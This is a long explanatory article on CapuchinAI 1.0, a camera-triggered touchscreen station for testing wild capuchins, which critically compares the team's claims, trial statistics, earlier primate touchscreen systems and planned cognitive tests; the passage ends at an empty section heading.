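False triggers are likely to be more common because the camera takes so many pictures of an empty platform. At one frame a second, it takes 28,800 in eight hours. If the detector mistakes leaves or shadows for a capuchin in one frame in 1,000, it will trigger falsely about 29 times a day. Requiring a detection in two or three consecutive frames would remove many of these errors, but not those caused by a shadow that doesn't move.

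A false trigger does little harm in CapuchinAI 1.0. It uses some power and storage, and somebody has to delete the clip, but no food comes out if no animal is at the screen. The exception is when the software mistakes a coati for a capuchin, because a coati that earned banana would come back. A fairly low detection threshold makes sense because missing a monkey is usually worse for the researchers than recording a useless clip, but a model that identifies which monkey earned each test score needs a stricter threshold.

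If the dispenser jams or runs empty, the program will keep recording touches and turning the motor as if the monkey had been fed. The monkey may give up, and its record could then look like that of an animal that never learned the task. *An open-source device for measuring food intake and operant behavior in rodent home-cages* describes FED3, a mouse feeder that guards against this with a sensor that checks whether a pellet is in the food well and logs the time when a mouse takes it. A simpler check would suit the capuchin station: comparing the number of slices missing from the dispenser at the end of the day with the number of recorded touches. The two should match if every touch is supposed to release one slice.

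A late reward can also slow learning. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, a review, concludes that food generally changes behaviour more when it follows the behaviour sooner. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice in rats*, healthy rats pressed a lever less often when food came 10 or 20 seconds after the press than when it came at once. The station should deliver food much faster, but a capuchin that is trying everything can touch the screen, slap the lid and bite the tray within two seconds. If the banana arrives after the bite, the monkey may well bite the tray again.

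Finally, a second monkey may touch the screen during another's visit. The station rewards that touch like any other, but one monkey may touch the screen while the other takes the slice of food, leaving the first without a reward. A person watching the video can usually work out what happened.

If the station gave each monkey its own test, it could record one animal's answer under another's name, because it would identify the monkey by a face in the picture but take the answer from a hand on the screen. Some stations for captive rhesus macaques avoid this by identifying the monkey by the arm it reaches with. In *Influences of demographic, seasonal, and social factors on automated touchscreen computer use*, a monkey reaches the screen through a hole five centimetres wide, and an antenna around the hole reads a chip in its arm. Wild capuchins would have to be caught to receive such chips, which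 the Taboga team wants to avoid. Without chips, the camera would need to follow the arm as well as recognise the face.

For now, an observer nearby can deal with many of these problems by clearing a jam, noting a monkey that the camera missed, or identifying which of two capuchins touched the screen. Benítez says the stations are meant to run under human oversight and that she is not ready to make them fully remote.

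### The preprint, the paper and the press release

The abstract of the preprint, *CapuchinAI 1.0*, describes individual testing as already possible with the system. The journal paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in full in *AI Automates Cognitive Testing of Wild Monkeys*, describes it as still to come. Emory University's release, like the preprint, describes it as already possible.

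| | Preprint abstract | Published abstract | Emory release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "real-time facial recognition" | "real-time species recognition" | Individual capuchins |
| Accuracy | Over 97%, for the face-recognition model | No figure | 97%, in field tests of the prototype |
| What earns food | Performance on the task | Any touch of a blue screen | Correct performance on the task |
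| A separate test for each monkey | Possible now | A goal of further work | Part of the system |

Ten monkeys "learned to trigger rewards" in the preprint but "triggered rewards" in the published abstract, a smaller edit in the same direction. The second wording is a weaker claim about the monkeys' thinking, because a monkey can trigger a reward by accident.

The evidence supports the published abstract. Sánchez Vargas describes removing individual identification from the station's software. Even if he had kept it, the model could identify only six monkeys, so it could not have correctly named at least ten of the 16 that came to the box. The station also didn't need to identify them, since every monkey saw the same blue square and got the same food for each touch.

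The release's figure probably comes from confusing two field tests. Benítez and Abernethy took the first version of the face-recognition software to Costa Rica, and its 97 percent accuracy in identifying six individual capuchins was measured partly on live footage from the field. The two-week trial of the station came later and used the simplified detector instead.

CapuchinAI 1.0 could not tell individual capuchins apart, so it could not count how many slices each monkey had received. A later Neuroscience News article mistakenly says that the software counts each monkey's rewards and stops the task for any animal that has reached its limit.

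## What 16 monkeys did in the two-week trial

Benítez and Sánchez Vargas were still adjusting the box at 11 p.m. the night before they flew to Costa Rica. According to Emory University, the team at Taboga got up at 4 a.m. to drive to the site, probably because the monkeys leave their sleeping place at about 5:30. They fixed the box to a platform, filled the dispenser with dried banana and waited nearby. They offered the station to two habituated groups in several sessions over two weeks. The screen showed the blue square, and every touch was rewarded with dried banana.

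Kovalaskas and colleagues report that between 2018 and 2022, Taboga's three habituated groups had 13 to 16 members (Mesas), 14 to 21 (Tenori) and 35 to 40 (Palmas). Any two of these groups would have had a total of 27 to 61 monkeys, including the young. If the trial used two of these groups, and they were still about that size, the 16 monkeys that came were between a quarter and 60 percent of the total. This is only a rough guide, because Palmas split in 2021 and all three groups may have changed by 2025.

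### From an empty platform to 16 visitors

No capuchin came for the first two days. The monkeys may have been afraid of the box, or they may not have passed the platform. Judging from the overlap that Kovalaskas and colleagues measured between two groups' ranges, Tenori used about 74 hectares and Palmas about 119. A group with that much forest can easily go two days without passing a particular platform.

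On the third day a large, dominant male arrived. According to Emory University, he climbed onto the box, slapped the back of it and finally slapped the screen. In The Star's account, he poked and prodded the device until his fingers landed on the screen. In both versions he earned his first slice by accident. He ate it and put his hand on the screen again, and a second slice dropped. Sánchez Vargas said it was almost like watching the monkey realise what he had to do.

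By the end of the trial, 16 monkeys had interacted with the station, including monkeys that explored it, according to The Star. Ten of them had triggered at least one reward, and eight had "formed and retained robust screen–reward associations", according to the journal abstract.

The abstract does not define "formed", "retained" or "robust". The Star reports more cautiously that at least eight monkeys "seemed to retain" what they had learned, and Nautilus takes the phrase to mean that the eight kept coming back to touch the screen. The count could depend on the definition. A monkey that touched the screen 20 times in one visit and never returned has probably learned something, but nobody can say whether it remembered. Another that touched the screen once on each of three days may have done so by chance each time. The monkeys also had little time to forget. Since none came before the third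 day, at most about 11 days separated a first reward from a last visit.

Two monkeys triggered a reward without forming a lasting association. They may have brushed the screen and eaten the banana without connecting the two, so the journal version's "triggered rewards" describes them better than "learned to trigger rewards", the wording in the preprint, *CapuchinAI 1.0*.

Some monkeys worked out how to use the box very quickly, while others took longer. Some watched their groupmates use it before trying it themselves. Those that examined the box with their lips ended up touching the screen with their lips to get banana.

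A monkey that watches first may learn only that the box is safe, because another monkey is sitting on it and eating. It may also notice that the others spend their time at the front, or learn that touching the screen brings food. Any of these would help it touch the screen sooner on its own first visit, so a latecomer that does so within seconds is not necessarily a faster learner than the male who had to discover everything himself.

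The monkey that climbed on the box and bit around the food opening never earned a slice. Sánchez Vargas said the monkey "just did not think to touch the screen", but the first visitor had behaved much like him, climbing up and slapping the box, and had touched the screen only by chance.

Luck of this kind could explain several of the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that before a monkey knows what the screen does, one in ten of its pokes, slaps and bites lands there. A monkey that gives up after ten tries then has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of never touching the screen and so earning nothing, however quickly it could have learned from a first reward. After 30 tries, the chance falls to 4 percent. The six monkeys that triggered no reward may therefore have been less persistent or less lucky than the others, or stronger animals may have kept them away from the screen.

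Trainers of captive monkeys can remove most of this luck. *Individualized Target Training Facilitated Transfer of Group Housed Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus apella)* describes how ten tufted capuchins learned in stages. Each monkey first heard a click and got food for approaching and touching its own target, a laminated coloured shape. It then followed the target into a test cubicle, practised there on smaller targets behind mesh or glass, and finally moved on to targets on a touchscreen. By then it knew that touching a target brought food. The monkeys at Taboga had no trainer, so they had to find out by themselves that their target, which was as large as the screen, was something to touch.

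### What 16 animals can settle

Ten of the 16 monkeys, or 62.5 percent, earned food. A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error for a primatologist using that figure to predict the share of visiting capuchins that would earn food in a similar trial elsewhere. Researchers usually express this margin as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples.

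With small samples, the 95 percent confidence interval given in most textbooks often captures the true share less than 95 percent of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true share is one half, the interval captures it 95 percent of the time with 17 animals, but 90 percent with 18 and 88 percent with 15. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either of two other methods, one of which is the Wilson interval.

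The Wilson interval contains every true share that could plausibly have produced the observed result. In symbols, it keeps each value of P for which

|p − P| ≤ 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of animals. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. Suppose that only 39 percent of visiting capuchins would ever trigger a reward. The standard error for 16 animals would then be about 12 percentage points, and the observed 62.5 percent would lie just under two standard errors above 39. A true share much lower than that would make ten successes in 16 too surprising. At the other end, a true share above 82 percent would make ten surprisingly few.

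| Result | Monkeys | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered a reward, of all that interacted | 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 39% to 82% |
| Formed and retained the association, of all that interacted | 8 of 16 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
| Formed and retained the association, of those that triggered a reward | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |

The trial therefore does not show whether most visiting capuchins would learn to use the station or fewer than a third would.

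Comparisons within the 16 are even weaker. Suppose that eight were male and eight female, and that six males (75 percent) and four females (50 percent) triggered a reward. If the ten successes fell at random among the 16 monkeys, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61 percent of the time. A split of seven to three or worse would occur about 12 percent of the time. Only an eight-to-two split would be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers want to know why some monkeys do better than others, which will require many more animals.

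These calculations also treat the 16 monkeys as independent cases, which they are not if they watch one another. If one monkey's success draws in five groupmates, their successes depend partly on the first. In the extreme case, if one monkey in each of the two groups found the screen by accident and all the others followed, the trial would contain only two independent discoveries.

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household or street. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* replaces the number of cases in the formula with an "effective sample size", the number of independent cases that would provide the same amount of information. If the 16 monkeys provided as much information as eight independent ones (an invented figure), the interval for the share that triggered a reward would widen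 to between 31 and 86 percent. To estimate the real figure, researchers would need to know which monkeys watched which others, and to have data from more than two groups.

No formula corrects for the fact that all 16 monkeys chose to come.

### Learning when every touch pays

Every touch of the blue screen counted as correct, so rising accuracy, the usual sign of learning, could not distinguish a monkey that understood the station from one that just liked hitting bright objects. The evidence for learning has to come from how fast a monkey touched the screen, how often it repeated the touch and whether it came back.

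Repeated touching alone is weak evidence. Capuchins handle, bite and bang most new things they find, so some would have touched the screen many times without any reward. Food can also excite an animal into doing more of everything. After a first slice of banana, a monkey might touch the screen, slap the lid and bite the tray twice as often.

Researchers could distinguish learning from excitement by also counting how often the monkey touched the rest of the box. Suppose two of its first 20 contacts were with the screen. If the first reward only made the monkey more active, about one contact in ten should still be with the screen, even if it touched the box more often. If it learned that touching the screen produced food, that share should rise, perhaps to 18 of the next 20. The touchscreen cannot detect contact with other parts of the box, such as a slap on the lid, and the webcam may not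 capture it, so an observer or a second camera would have to record it.

Some monkeys touched the screen with their lips. They had explored the box with their mouths from the start, so these touches could have been further exploration. They would be good evidence of learning if a monkey stopped mouthing the wood and the tray and used its lips only on the screen.

A return visit is stronger evidence if the monkey goes straight to the screen. A monkey that remembered only that the box had banana in it would search all over it again. If a monkey took six minutes to touch the screen on its first visit and ten seconds the next day, the most likely explanation is that it remembered the screen. The team should be able to measure this delay for each visit from the station's video and touch records, as long as the detector registered the monkey when it arrived.

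A comparison group would also help. Harrison and co-authors gave wild vervet monkeys a simple associative learning task to check that they were engaging meaningfully with a touchscreen, and compared their performance with that of vervets in a sanctuary. Testing captive white-faced capuchins with the same box would show whether the wild ones learned quickly, as the abstract's phrase "rapid habituation and learning rates" implies, or at about an average rate.

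I think most of the eight probably learned that touching the screen produced food. It is hard to explain otherwise why they kept using the machine over repeated visits, and the task is easy for an animal as inventive as a capuchin. But the evidence is mainly the researchers' description of what they saw, since a perfect score on this task doesn't prove that a monkey learned anything. There is much less support for Emory University's statement that the trial showed the system "mapping individual differences across tasks", because the trial had only one task, and a monkey's speed on it depended partly on when it arrived and whom it had watched.

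The blue square task was still a good way to get the monkeys used to the station, which is what the team designed it to do. A wild capuchin that touches the screen three times without getting a reward can walk off, and the researchers would then lose both a participant and the footage they wanted of its face.

### Giving a monkey a way to be wrong

The simplest improvement is a smaller target. If the blue square filled a quarter of the screen and touches elsewhere earned no reward, a monkey slapping at random would hit it about a quarter of the time. The chance of at least eight hits in ten would be about one in 2,400. The square would have to move between trials, because otherwise a monkey that always slapped the lower left corner would get a perfect score if the square was there. Researchers could shrink the square gradually as each monkey improved, as the trainers of the captive capuchins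 did.

A small target would show that a monkey aims at the square. To test whether it does this for food, the researchers could leave the square on and stop the rewards for a few minutes. A monkey that wants the food should then touch the square less, possibly after a burst of harder slapping, and touch it more when the banana returns. A monkey that likes the colour or the light should keep touching the screen about as often as before. This test is weak by itself, because a monkey that had learned only that the box gives food might also lose interest in the box. It is also risky in a forest, where a disappointed monkey may not come back.

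A second stimulus gives the clearest result. Suppose the screen shows a green square that earns food and a red one that does not, and the two swap sides at random. A monkey that ignores colour will be right half the time and has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten. With ten such monkeys, the chance that at least one does this well by luck is about 10 percent, so a researcher would want longer runs or a second day's results before concluding that any monkey had learned. The monkeys would still earn food on about half of their early tries, which should keep many of them at the screen while they learn.

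Even then, the score would not show what the monkey had learned. In *Touchscreen Tasks for Cognitive Testing in Domestic Goats (Capra hircus)*, Gao, Yamanashi and Tanaka (2025) trained goats step by step to use a touchscreen and then to find the odd item in a display. The goats could do the task, but the results suggested they may have relied on a perceptual strategy and never learned the rule of choosing the odd one. A capuchin that reliably picks green may likewise have learned to look for green, to avoid red or to touch whichever square is brighter. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by pairing green with a new colour, then red with a new colour, and varying the brightness of each.

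## How earlier touchscreen stations worked, and what is new here

Researchers in South Africa had already taken wild monkeys through most of these steps, from a screen that rewarded every touch to a choice between two pictures. Harrison, Mohr and van de Waal (2023), in *Lab cognition going wild*, offered a portable touchscreen to eight groups of vervet monkeys, 240 animals in all. Four groups, with 178 monkeys, lived wild in a game reserve, and the other four, with 62, lived in outdoor enclosures at a sanctuary for orphaned and injured vervets.

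Testing monkeys in a group requires getting one animal at a time to the screen, identifying it, and keeping the equipment running, ideally without a person beside it. Laboratories had worked on these problems for years before CapuchinAI, and two of their devices, the XBI (2016) and Mymou (2018), already had some similar features.

### The wild vervets

The vervet team adapted a touchscreen built for apes in zoos. A metal case held a laptop, an infrared frame that detected touches and a dispenser of soaked corn. It weighed about 15 kilograms, according to Mohr's doctoral thesis (2023), also called *Lab cognition going wild*. Mohr and her assistants carried it on their backs across rivers and hills to the trees where the monkeys slept, fixed it to a trunk and took it home the same day. They did this about twice a week between May 2019 and January 2022, with long breaks during the pandemic.

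The first task was almost the same as the one at Taboga. The screen showed a blue square on a white background, and a touch anywhere on it earned three or four kernels of corn. In the second task, only touches on the square earned corn, and in the third, the square moved after each correct touch. To pass either of these, a monkey needed nine correct touches out of ten, eight out of ten twice in a row, or seven out of ten three times in a row. Monkeys that passed the third task went on to choose between two patterned shapes, only one of which earned a reward.

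*Touchscreen device proves useful for studying wild primates*, a British Ecological Society release (2023), says that Mohr carefully selected the monkeys she would follow, but according to the paper, the researchers chose the groups and any member could come to the screen. Someone standing at least five metres away recognised the monkey and entered its name on a tablet so that it got the right task. Before collecting data, each assistant had to pass a test by repeatedly naming every monkey in the group. Wild monkeys were already getting individual tasks at a touchscreen, but a person had to identify them, which later versions of CapuchinAI are meant to do by face recognition.

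About half of the wild vervets tried the screen at least once, from 47 percent of young females to 55 percent of young males. At the sanctuary, the share ranged from 59 to 81 percent across the same age and sex classes. The relative gap was much wider in any single session. In Harrison and colleagues' model, a typical wild vervet had about a 2 percent chance of taking part in a session of average length (log-odds of −4.05), and a typical sanctuary vervet had about an 11 percent chance (log-odds of −2.09).

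The researchers attribute this mainly to free time, since sanctuary monkeys don't have to find food or watch for predators. They add that the sanctuary groups were mostly smaller, so each monkey had fewer rivals for the screen. A related experiment, reprinted with Mohr's thesis, supports a third explanation, habituation to humans. Captive vervets approached new objects most often, habituated wild vervets less often, and an unhabituated wild group least. Free time can't easily explain the difference between the wild groups, since they all had to forage and avoid predators. But only one group was unhabituated, and it may have been unusual in other ways.

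Among wild adults, females were more likely than males to take part in a given session. In this population, females often dominate males, and some females were pregnant or nursing and needed extra food. But similar shares of adult males (55 percent) and adult females (53 percent) tried the screen at least once. Males seem to have taken part less because they returned less often, a difference that wouldn't show up in a count of monkeys that ever touched the screen.

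The wild monkeys that learned the moving-square task did so about as quickly as the captive ones. The comparison included only monkeys that passed, 15 wild and eight from the sanctuary, and left out those that gave up. Eighty-six wild monkeys had taken part in the second and third tasks. The sanctuary monkeys needed an estimated 38 percent more attempts, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 22 percent fewer to nearly two and a half times as many. The result therefore rules out only a very large advantage for captive monkeys. When the University of Lausanne announced the results, the team was still comparing wild and captive monkeys on harder tests.

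### Getting one monkey to the screen

In a laboratory, the simplest way to test a monkey alone is to close the door of a cage compartment. *A cage-based training, cognitive testing and enrichment system optimized for rhesus macaques* (Calapai, Berger and colleagues, 2016) describes the XBI, a touchscreen at the end of a metal funnel that replaces one wall of the compartment. Most of the 11 macaques used it alone, usually within sight of their group, and three others used it together.

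Nine of the macaques had never seen a touchscreen, and the researchers gave them no training. For 90 minutes a day over two weeks, the screen showed a large square, which was blue for all but one macaque. Touching the square produced fruit-flavoured water, and touching the background ended the trial without a reward. Eight macaques touched the square within the first 20 minutes, and the ninth never touched the screen.

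That first success is weak evidence of learning. The square was 20 centimetres wide on a screen of about 30 by 23, so it covered 58 percent of the surface, and a monkey touching at random would be right more often than not. The rise in the share of successful touches over the following sessions, both for the group of three and for four of the six that worked alone, is stronger evidence. CapuchinAI 1.0 could not show such a rise because its square filled the screen.

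Researchers can't confine wild monkeys with a touchscreen, but they can choose where to put it. The vervet team took its screen to monkeys that were still at their sleeping trees, while the capuchin team fixed its box to a platform and waited. A monkey approached the vervet screen within two minutes in each of the five wild groups that first saw it, whereas no capuchin visited the box at Taboga for two days. Most of the vervet groups also had years of experience with food puzzles. A fixed station may get fewer visitors, but researchers don't have to carry it to the monkeys each morning.

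Once the vervets had found the screen, a few of them tended to monopolize it. Mohr describes two sisters in the largest wild group who limited their younger brother's access. At the sanctuary, one adult female drove off almost everyone else, even when the researchers put corn on the other side of the enclosure to distract her. One screen can serve only a limited number of monkeys before the group moves on, and the thesis's estimates imply four to six participants in an average session, whether the group had 15 monkeys or 65.

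Harrison and colleagues suggest teaching each monkey a pattern that signals its turn, and blocking the screen for all the others. A person could run such a system by hand, but an automatic version would have to identify the monkey at the screen.

### Knowing which monkey it is

If researchers don't need to know an animal's identity during the test, they can work it out afterwards from video. Calapai and colleagues checked that this was possible for the three macaques that shared the XBI, but they did not do it for all the recordings and reported the three monkeys' results combined.

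The time needed to code video depends on how many trials the monkeys complete. *Mymou* (Butler and Kennerley, 2018) reports an average of 1,239 trials a day from two macaques. If identifying the monkey took five seconds per trial (an invented figure), coding a day's trials would take about an hour and three-quarters. Wild monkeys complete far fewer trials, so coding takes less time, but the coder has to recognize many more animals, in worse light.

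Software can now do part of this. Schofield, Albery and colleagues (2023), in *Automated face recognition using deep neural networks produces robust primate social networks*, applied face recognition to archived video of wild animals. Earth Species Project's *What Can a Primate Face Tell Us?* (2026) reports that its PrimateFace tools reduce days of footage to minutes of review, and that users can set up individual recognition in under an hour. However fast the coding becomes, identifying a monkey after the session is too late to choose which test it sees.

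A radio tag, a small implanted chip that sends its number to a nearby antenna, identifies a monkey immediately. Most touchscreens that use tags make the monkey reach through a port with an antenna coil around it, like the rhesus stations that read a chip in the arm. Working at Emory more than a decade before CapuchinAI, Gazes, Brown and colleagues (2012) found in *Automated cognitive testing of monkeys in social groups* that automated testing in a group gave results comparable to testing monkeys individually in a laboratory. Butler and Kennerley list the Emory system among those that use tags, along with Fagot and Bonté's 2010 system, in which a troop of semi-free-ranging baboons used a set of automatic test stations.

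Tags also prevent an error that face recognition can make, which is mistaking an unfamiliar monkey for one it has learned to identify. The computer receives no number from a monkey without a tag, so it cannot confuse that monkey with a tagged one. But in the wild, researchers would have to catch and sedate every animal to tag it, including each new infant and each male that later joined from another group. Harrison and colleagues would consider tags only where researchers already sedate the animals for another reason, such as fitting GPS collars.

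Mymou identifies monkeys immediately without a chip. It is an Android tablet in a plastic holder on the side of a cage, with a wireless link to a pump that dispenses juice. When a monkey touches the screen to start a trial, the tablet photographs it, crops the image to 80 by 82 pixels and passes it to a small neural network. The network identifies the monkey in just under 0.3 seconds, soon enough to load that monkey's task. Because the touch triggers the photograph, the monkey in the photograph is probably the one that touched the screen. This is harder to ensure with the capuchin station, which uses a separate camera program.

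Butler and Kennerley trained the network on half of 6,512 pictures of two macaques, and it identified the monkey correctly in 98.9 percent of the other half. They then added two more and trained the network on 240 pictures of each of the four. Accuracy was 99.0 percent, and 93.8 percent with only 40 training pictures of each.

These scores are as high as those for the six capuchins, but the task was easier. The monkeys sat directly in front of the tablet, and no stranger could enter the cage. The researchers also shuffled the pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, so some test pictures may have been near-copies of training ones. The pictures of each newcomer all came from one two-hour session, which makes near-copies more likely.

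Mymou could give each monkey its own task, but in the paper's main example both macaques did the same one. They had to learn how 16 pictures were linked and find a route from one picture to another. Over 18 sessions, one monkey improved from 43 to 78 percent correct on two-step routes and the other from 49 to 91 percent. According to the paper, no earlier automated system for training monkeys had used real-time face recognition. Yang and colleagues recently developed a related program for marmosets.

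### Running without a person

Mymou ran for up to 12 hours a day. It could restart itself after an error and email the researchers about a low battery or a struggling monkey. The XBI team controlled three devices in two buildings from one computer. Both systems had the advantages of running in animal housing, with mains electricity and staff who came in every day to clean.

The vervet screen recorded touches and dispensed corn automatically, but a person had to do almost everything else. Its wireless link had a range of about 10 metres and slowed in fog. Dirt from the monkeys' hands blocked the infrared beams, and corn jammed in the dispenser. Predators and alarm calls also ended sessions. The four wild groups had the screen for about 294 hours in total, always with someone nearby, and 15 monkeys passed the moving-square task. That is nearly 20 hours of attended screen time for each monkey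 that passed, although some of those hours were spent on the later tests.

An unattended screen would save much of this time. It would also make the monkeys less likely to associate people with food, an association that Harrison and colleagues warn can be dangerous in some species. Mohr adds that an unattended screen would lower the risk of passing on disease.

| System | Setting | Who or what identified the monkey | Task | Work left for people | Animals |
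|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBI, Calapai and colleagues | Laboratory cages | Separation, or people watching video | Touch a large square | Mounting, refilling, cleaning | 9 in the first test |
| Mymou, Butler and Kennerley | Laboratory cages | Face recognition during the trial | Find a route between linked pictures | Refilling, collecting data | 2, then 4 for face recognition |
| Vervet screen, Harrison and colleagues | 4 wild and 4 sanctuary groups | A person at the site | Touch a square, then choose between shapes | Carrying, naming monkeys, operating | 240 in the groups |
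| CapuchinAI 1.0 | 2 wild groups | People; software detected only the species | Touch a blue screen | Setting up, supervising, naming monkeys | 16 visitors |

### Whether CapuchinAI is the first of its kind

Emory University describes the CapuchinAI paper as a roadmap for "the first scalable, systematic way" of testing how wild primates think and tracking their abilities over time. Because a roadmap is a plan, the claim is mostly about later versions. The Leakey Foundation, which helped fund the work, also describes a roadmap towards systematic, scalable testing but doesn't use the word "first".

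Most of CapuchinAI's features had appeared in earlier systems. The vervet team had shown that wild primates will learn to use a touchscreen, and the press release about their study also used the phrase "for the first time". Macaques and vervets had both earned rewards by touching a blue square. Mymou had combined face recognition with a touchscreen, using free software and about £385 of parts, excluding the juice pump.

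The idea of combining these parts in a forest had also already been published. Harrison and colleagues proposed adding automatic face recognition to their screen so that it could give each monkey the right task and stay in the field for long periods. The Emory and Georgia Tech team had announced a similar plan in July 2022, about six months before the vervet results came out, so the two groups may have had the idea independently.

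The capuchin trial added a portable, battery-powered box whose software detected a wild monkey and started filming it. Nobody had to operate the screen from a tablet, and every visit produced pictures for training the next model. This is a useful advance on the vervet equipment, but a smaller one than Emory's description suggests, because the vervet team needed a person at the screen mainly to identify the monkey, and CapuchinAI 1.0 could not do that either.

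The word "systematic" describes the earlier work better than the capuchin trial. The vervet researchers used a graded series of tasks with fixed pass marks for more than two years, and they counted the monkeys that stayed away. Researchers have also tested free-ranging monkeys systematically without a machine. For *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi‐free‐ranging rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, two experimenters walked around an island looking for particular animals, gave each one two tests, and looked for the same animals again a year later.

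Captive studies have tested monkeys more extensively than the capuchin trial, which had one task and lasted two weeks. In *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, six rhesus macaques did the same four tasks at touchscreens in their home cages over 338 sessions, more than 50 for each monkey. Automated testing is also spreading to more species. *CalliCog* is a free system that tests marmosets in their cages without human help, and *Implementation of automated cognitive testing systems for socially housed rhesus (Macaca mulatta)* (2024) extended group testing to squirrel monkeys, small relatives of the capuchins.

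The case for "scalable" is stronger. The box is cheap and the plans are public, so a team could put out several at once, which was hardly possible with a 15-kilogram case that people had to carry to the monkeys. Each new site would still need a habituated group, people who know its members by sight and a set of labelled faces. Harrison and colleagues warn that automation would not stop a few animals from taking over the screen, so it might produce more data without testing more monkeys. A second or third box would help, since one dominant monkey cannot guard them all.

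## Giving each monkey its own test

More boxes would let more monkeys take part, but the team can't give each monkey its own test until it has retrained its face-recognition model on the videos of the 16 capuchins that came in 2025. According to Emory University, the station in the next version should load the test for a monkey's "level" in a sequence if the model recognises that monkey, and show the blue square if it doesn't. The station should also switch tests when one known monkey takes over from another, and limit how many rewards each monkey can earn in a session.

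The Star also reports that the stations will hold a library of tasks and resume each monkey's test where it left off. The team planned to pilot the stations in the summer of 2026, but no report of those pilots had appeared by early December, so these features remain plans. Emory University describes the reward limit as if it already existed, but CapuchinAI 1.0 could not tell monkeys apart, and Nautilus describes the limit as part of the next version.

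A model that could recognize only these 16 would leave most of the site's 100 or so capuchins on the blue square. That suits a newcomer, which has to learn to touch the screen anyway. But an unrecognized monkey that has mastered the blue square cannot move on until somebody identifies it in the videos and retrains the model. The Tico Times reports that the long-term researchers concentrate on four of the more than 14 groups in the area, so they may not know every visitor by sight.

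The planned tests cover learning, impulse control, flexibility, and short- and long-term memory. For learning, the researchers could count how many tries a monkey needs before it reliably picks the one colour that earns food. The tests of impulse control and flexibility will use green and red squares.

### Touching green and leaving red alone

Impulse control is the ability to resist doing something one is inclined to do. The team plans to test it with a go/no-go task, in which a monkey earns food for touching a green square and for ignoring a red one. *Validation of a battery of inhibitory control tasks reveals a multifaceted structure* describes a similar touchscreen task for primates, but there red meant touch and green meant hold back. The example below swaps those colours to match the plan for Taboga.

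A session has 40 trials in random order. In 30 of them, a green square appears, and the monkey earns banana by touching it within 15 seconds. These trials build up a habit of touching, so after several green squares the monkey may already be reaching when a red one appears. Red squares appear in the other ten trials. If the monkey holds back for two seconds, the red square disappears and banana drops out. If it touches the square, it gets nothing and the screen goes blank for three seconds.

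The researchers first tried a shorter time limit for touching the "go" shape, but the monkeys often left because they missed rewards. In *The Joint Simon task is not joint for capuchin monkeys*, researchers taught capuchins a go/no-go task with a cursor, and the computer blocked every wrong move in the first 20 trials. A touchscreen can't stop a monkey's hand, so the Taboga team could instead show the first red squares for only half a second and lengthen the wait as the monkey improves.

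The results should give the share of green squares the monkey touched and the share of red ones separately, because a single percentage can hide very different behaviour. In a test with 30 green squares and ten red ones, a monkey that touches everything gets 75 percent of the trials right without showing any self-control. One monkey might touch all 30 green squares and five red ones, while another touches 25 green squares and no red ones. Both get 35 of the 40 trials right, but only the first has trouble holding back.

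A monkey that never touches the red square may be chewing or watching a rival rather than controlling an impulse. The station could check by making the monkey touch a small start square before each trial, which would show that it was at the screen and ready. *Heterogeneity of performances in several inhibitory control tasks* predicted that low-ranking macaques would do better at go/no-go because they often have to hold back from food and fights near higher-ranking ones. In a forest, a low-ranking capuchin might also leave the red square alone because a dominant male is sitting nearby.

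Touching red has other explanations. Seitz and colleagues found that their grackles sometimes set off the screen with their breast or tail, and they recommend counting only touches on the square itself and checking them against video. A monkey may also not have learned the rule yet, or may not see the difference between the colours. Male white-faced capuchins and some females have only two types of colour-sensitive cell, and have trouble telling red from green. The other females have three types, as most people do. If the squares differed only in colour, males might touch red more often because they could not tell it from green, and so appear more impulsive than females.

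Using different shapes would avoid this problem. The macaques in *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive* had to touch a rectangle and leave a circle alone. The Taboga team could also show both squares side by side before the go/no-go test. A monkey that reliably picks green can tell the squares apart, so its later touches on red are better evidence of poor control.

### When the colours swap

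The flexibility test reverses the rules of the green-square, red-square task, so a monkey now earns food by touching the red square and by not touching the green one.

| Square | What the monkey does | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Touches it | Food | No food |
| Green | Holds back | No food | Food |
| Red | Touches it | No food | Food |
| Red | Holds back | Food | No food |

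A monkey's flexibility shows in how long it repeats the same mistake after the swap, not in the first mistake, which it makes before it can know that the rule has changed. A monkey that sticks to its old habit of touching green and ignoring red goes from earning food on every trial to earning none, so a wild capuchin might well leave before it discovers the new rule.

In their reversal task, the macaque researchers showed both shapes at once and left them on the screen until the animal touched the right one. A capuchin that got nothing for touching green would probably soon try red. But this version tests choice between two squares without requiring the monkey to wait, so its scores would not be directly comparable with those from a reversed go/no-go task.

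One way to score a reversal is to subtract the number of trials an animal needed to learn the first rule from the number it needed to learn the second. *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* used this score for great-tailed grackles, which had to get at least 17 of their latest 20 choices right to pass. A monkey choosing at random would do that well in about one in 780 sets of 20 choices, but a long test would give it many chances to pass by luck.

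Suppose one capuchin learns the first rule in 40 trials and the second in 110, while another takes 100 and 170. Both score 70, the difference between the two counts. But the first monkey needed almost three times as many trials for the second rule as for the first, while the other needed less than twice as many. Researchers should therefore report both counts along with the difference.

A slow reversal may also reflect a stronger habit. A monkey that did 300 trials under the old rule has had far more practice at touching green than one that did 60. Swapping the colours as soon as each monkey passes would reduce this difference. The team could also check whether the score measures a lasting trait. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures* tested whether the same grackles did well across several reversals in a row, and compared these results with how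 quickly the birds changed tactics on a puzzle box when their usual way of getting food stopped working. Repeated reversals would be easy to run at Taboga, since the software could swap the colours as often as the researchers liked.

### What a memory test could look like

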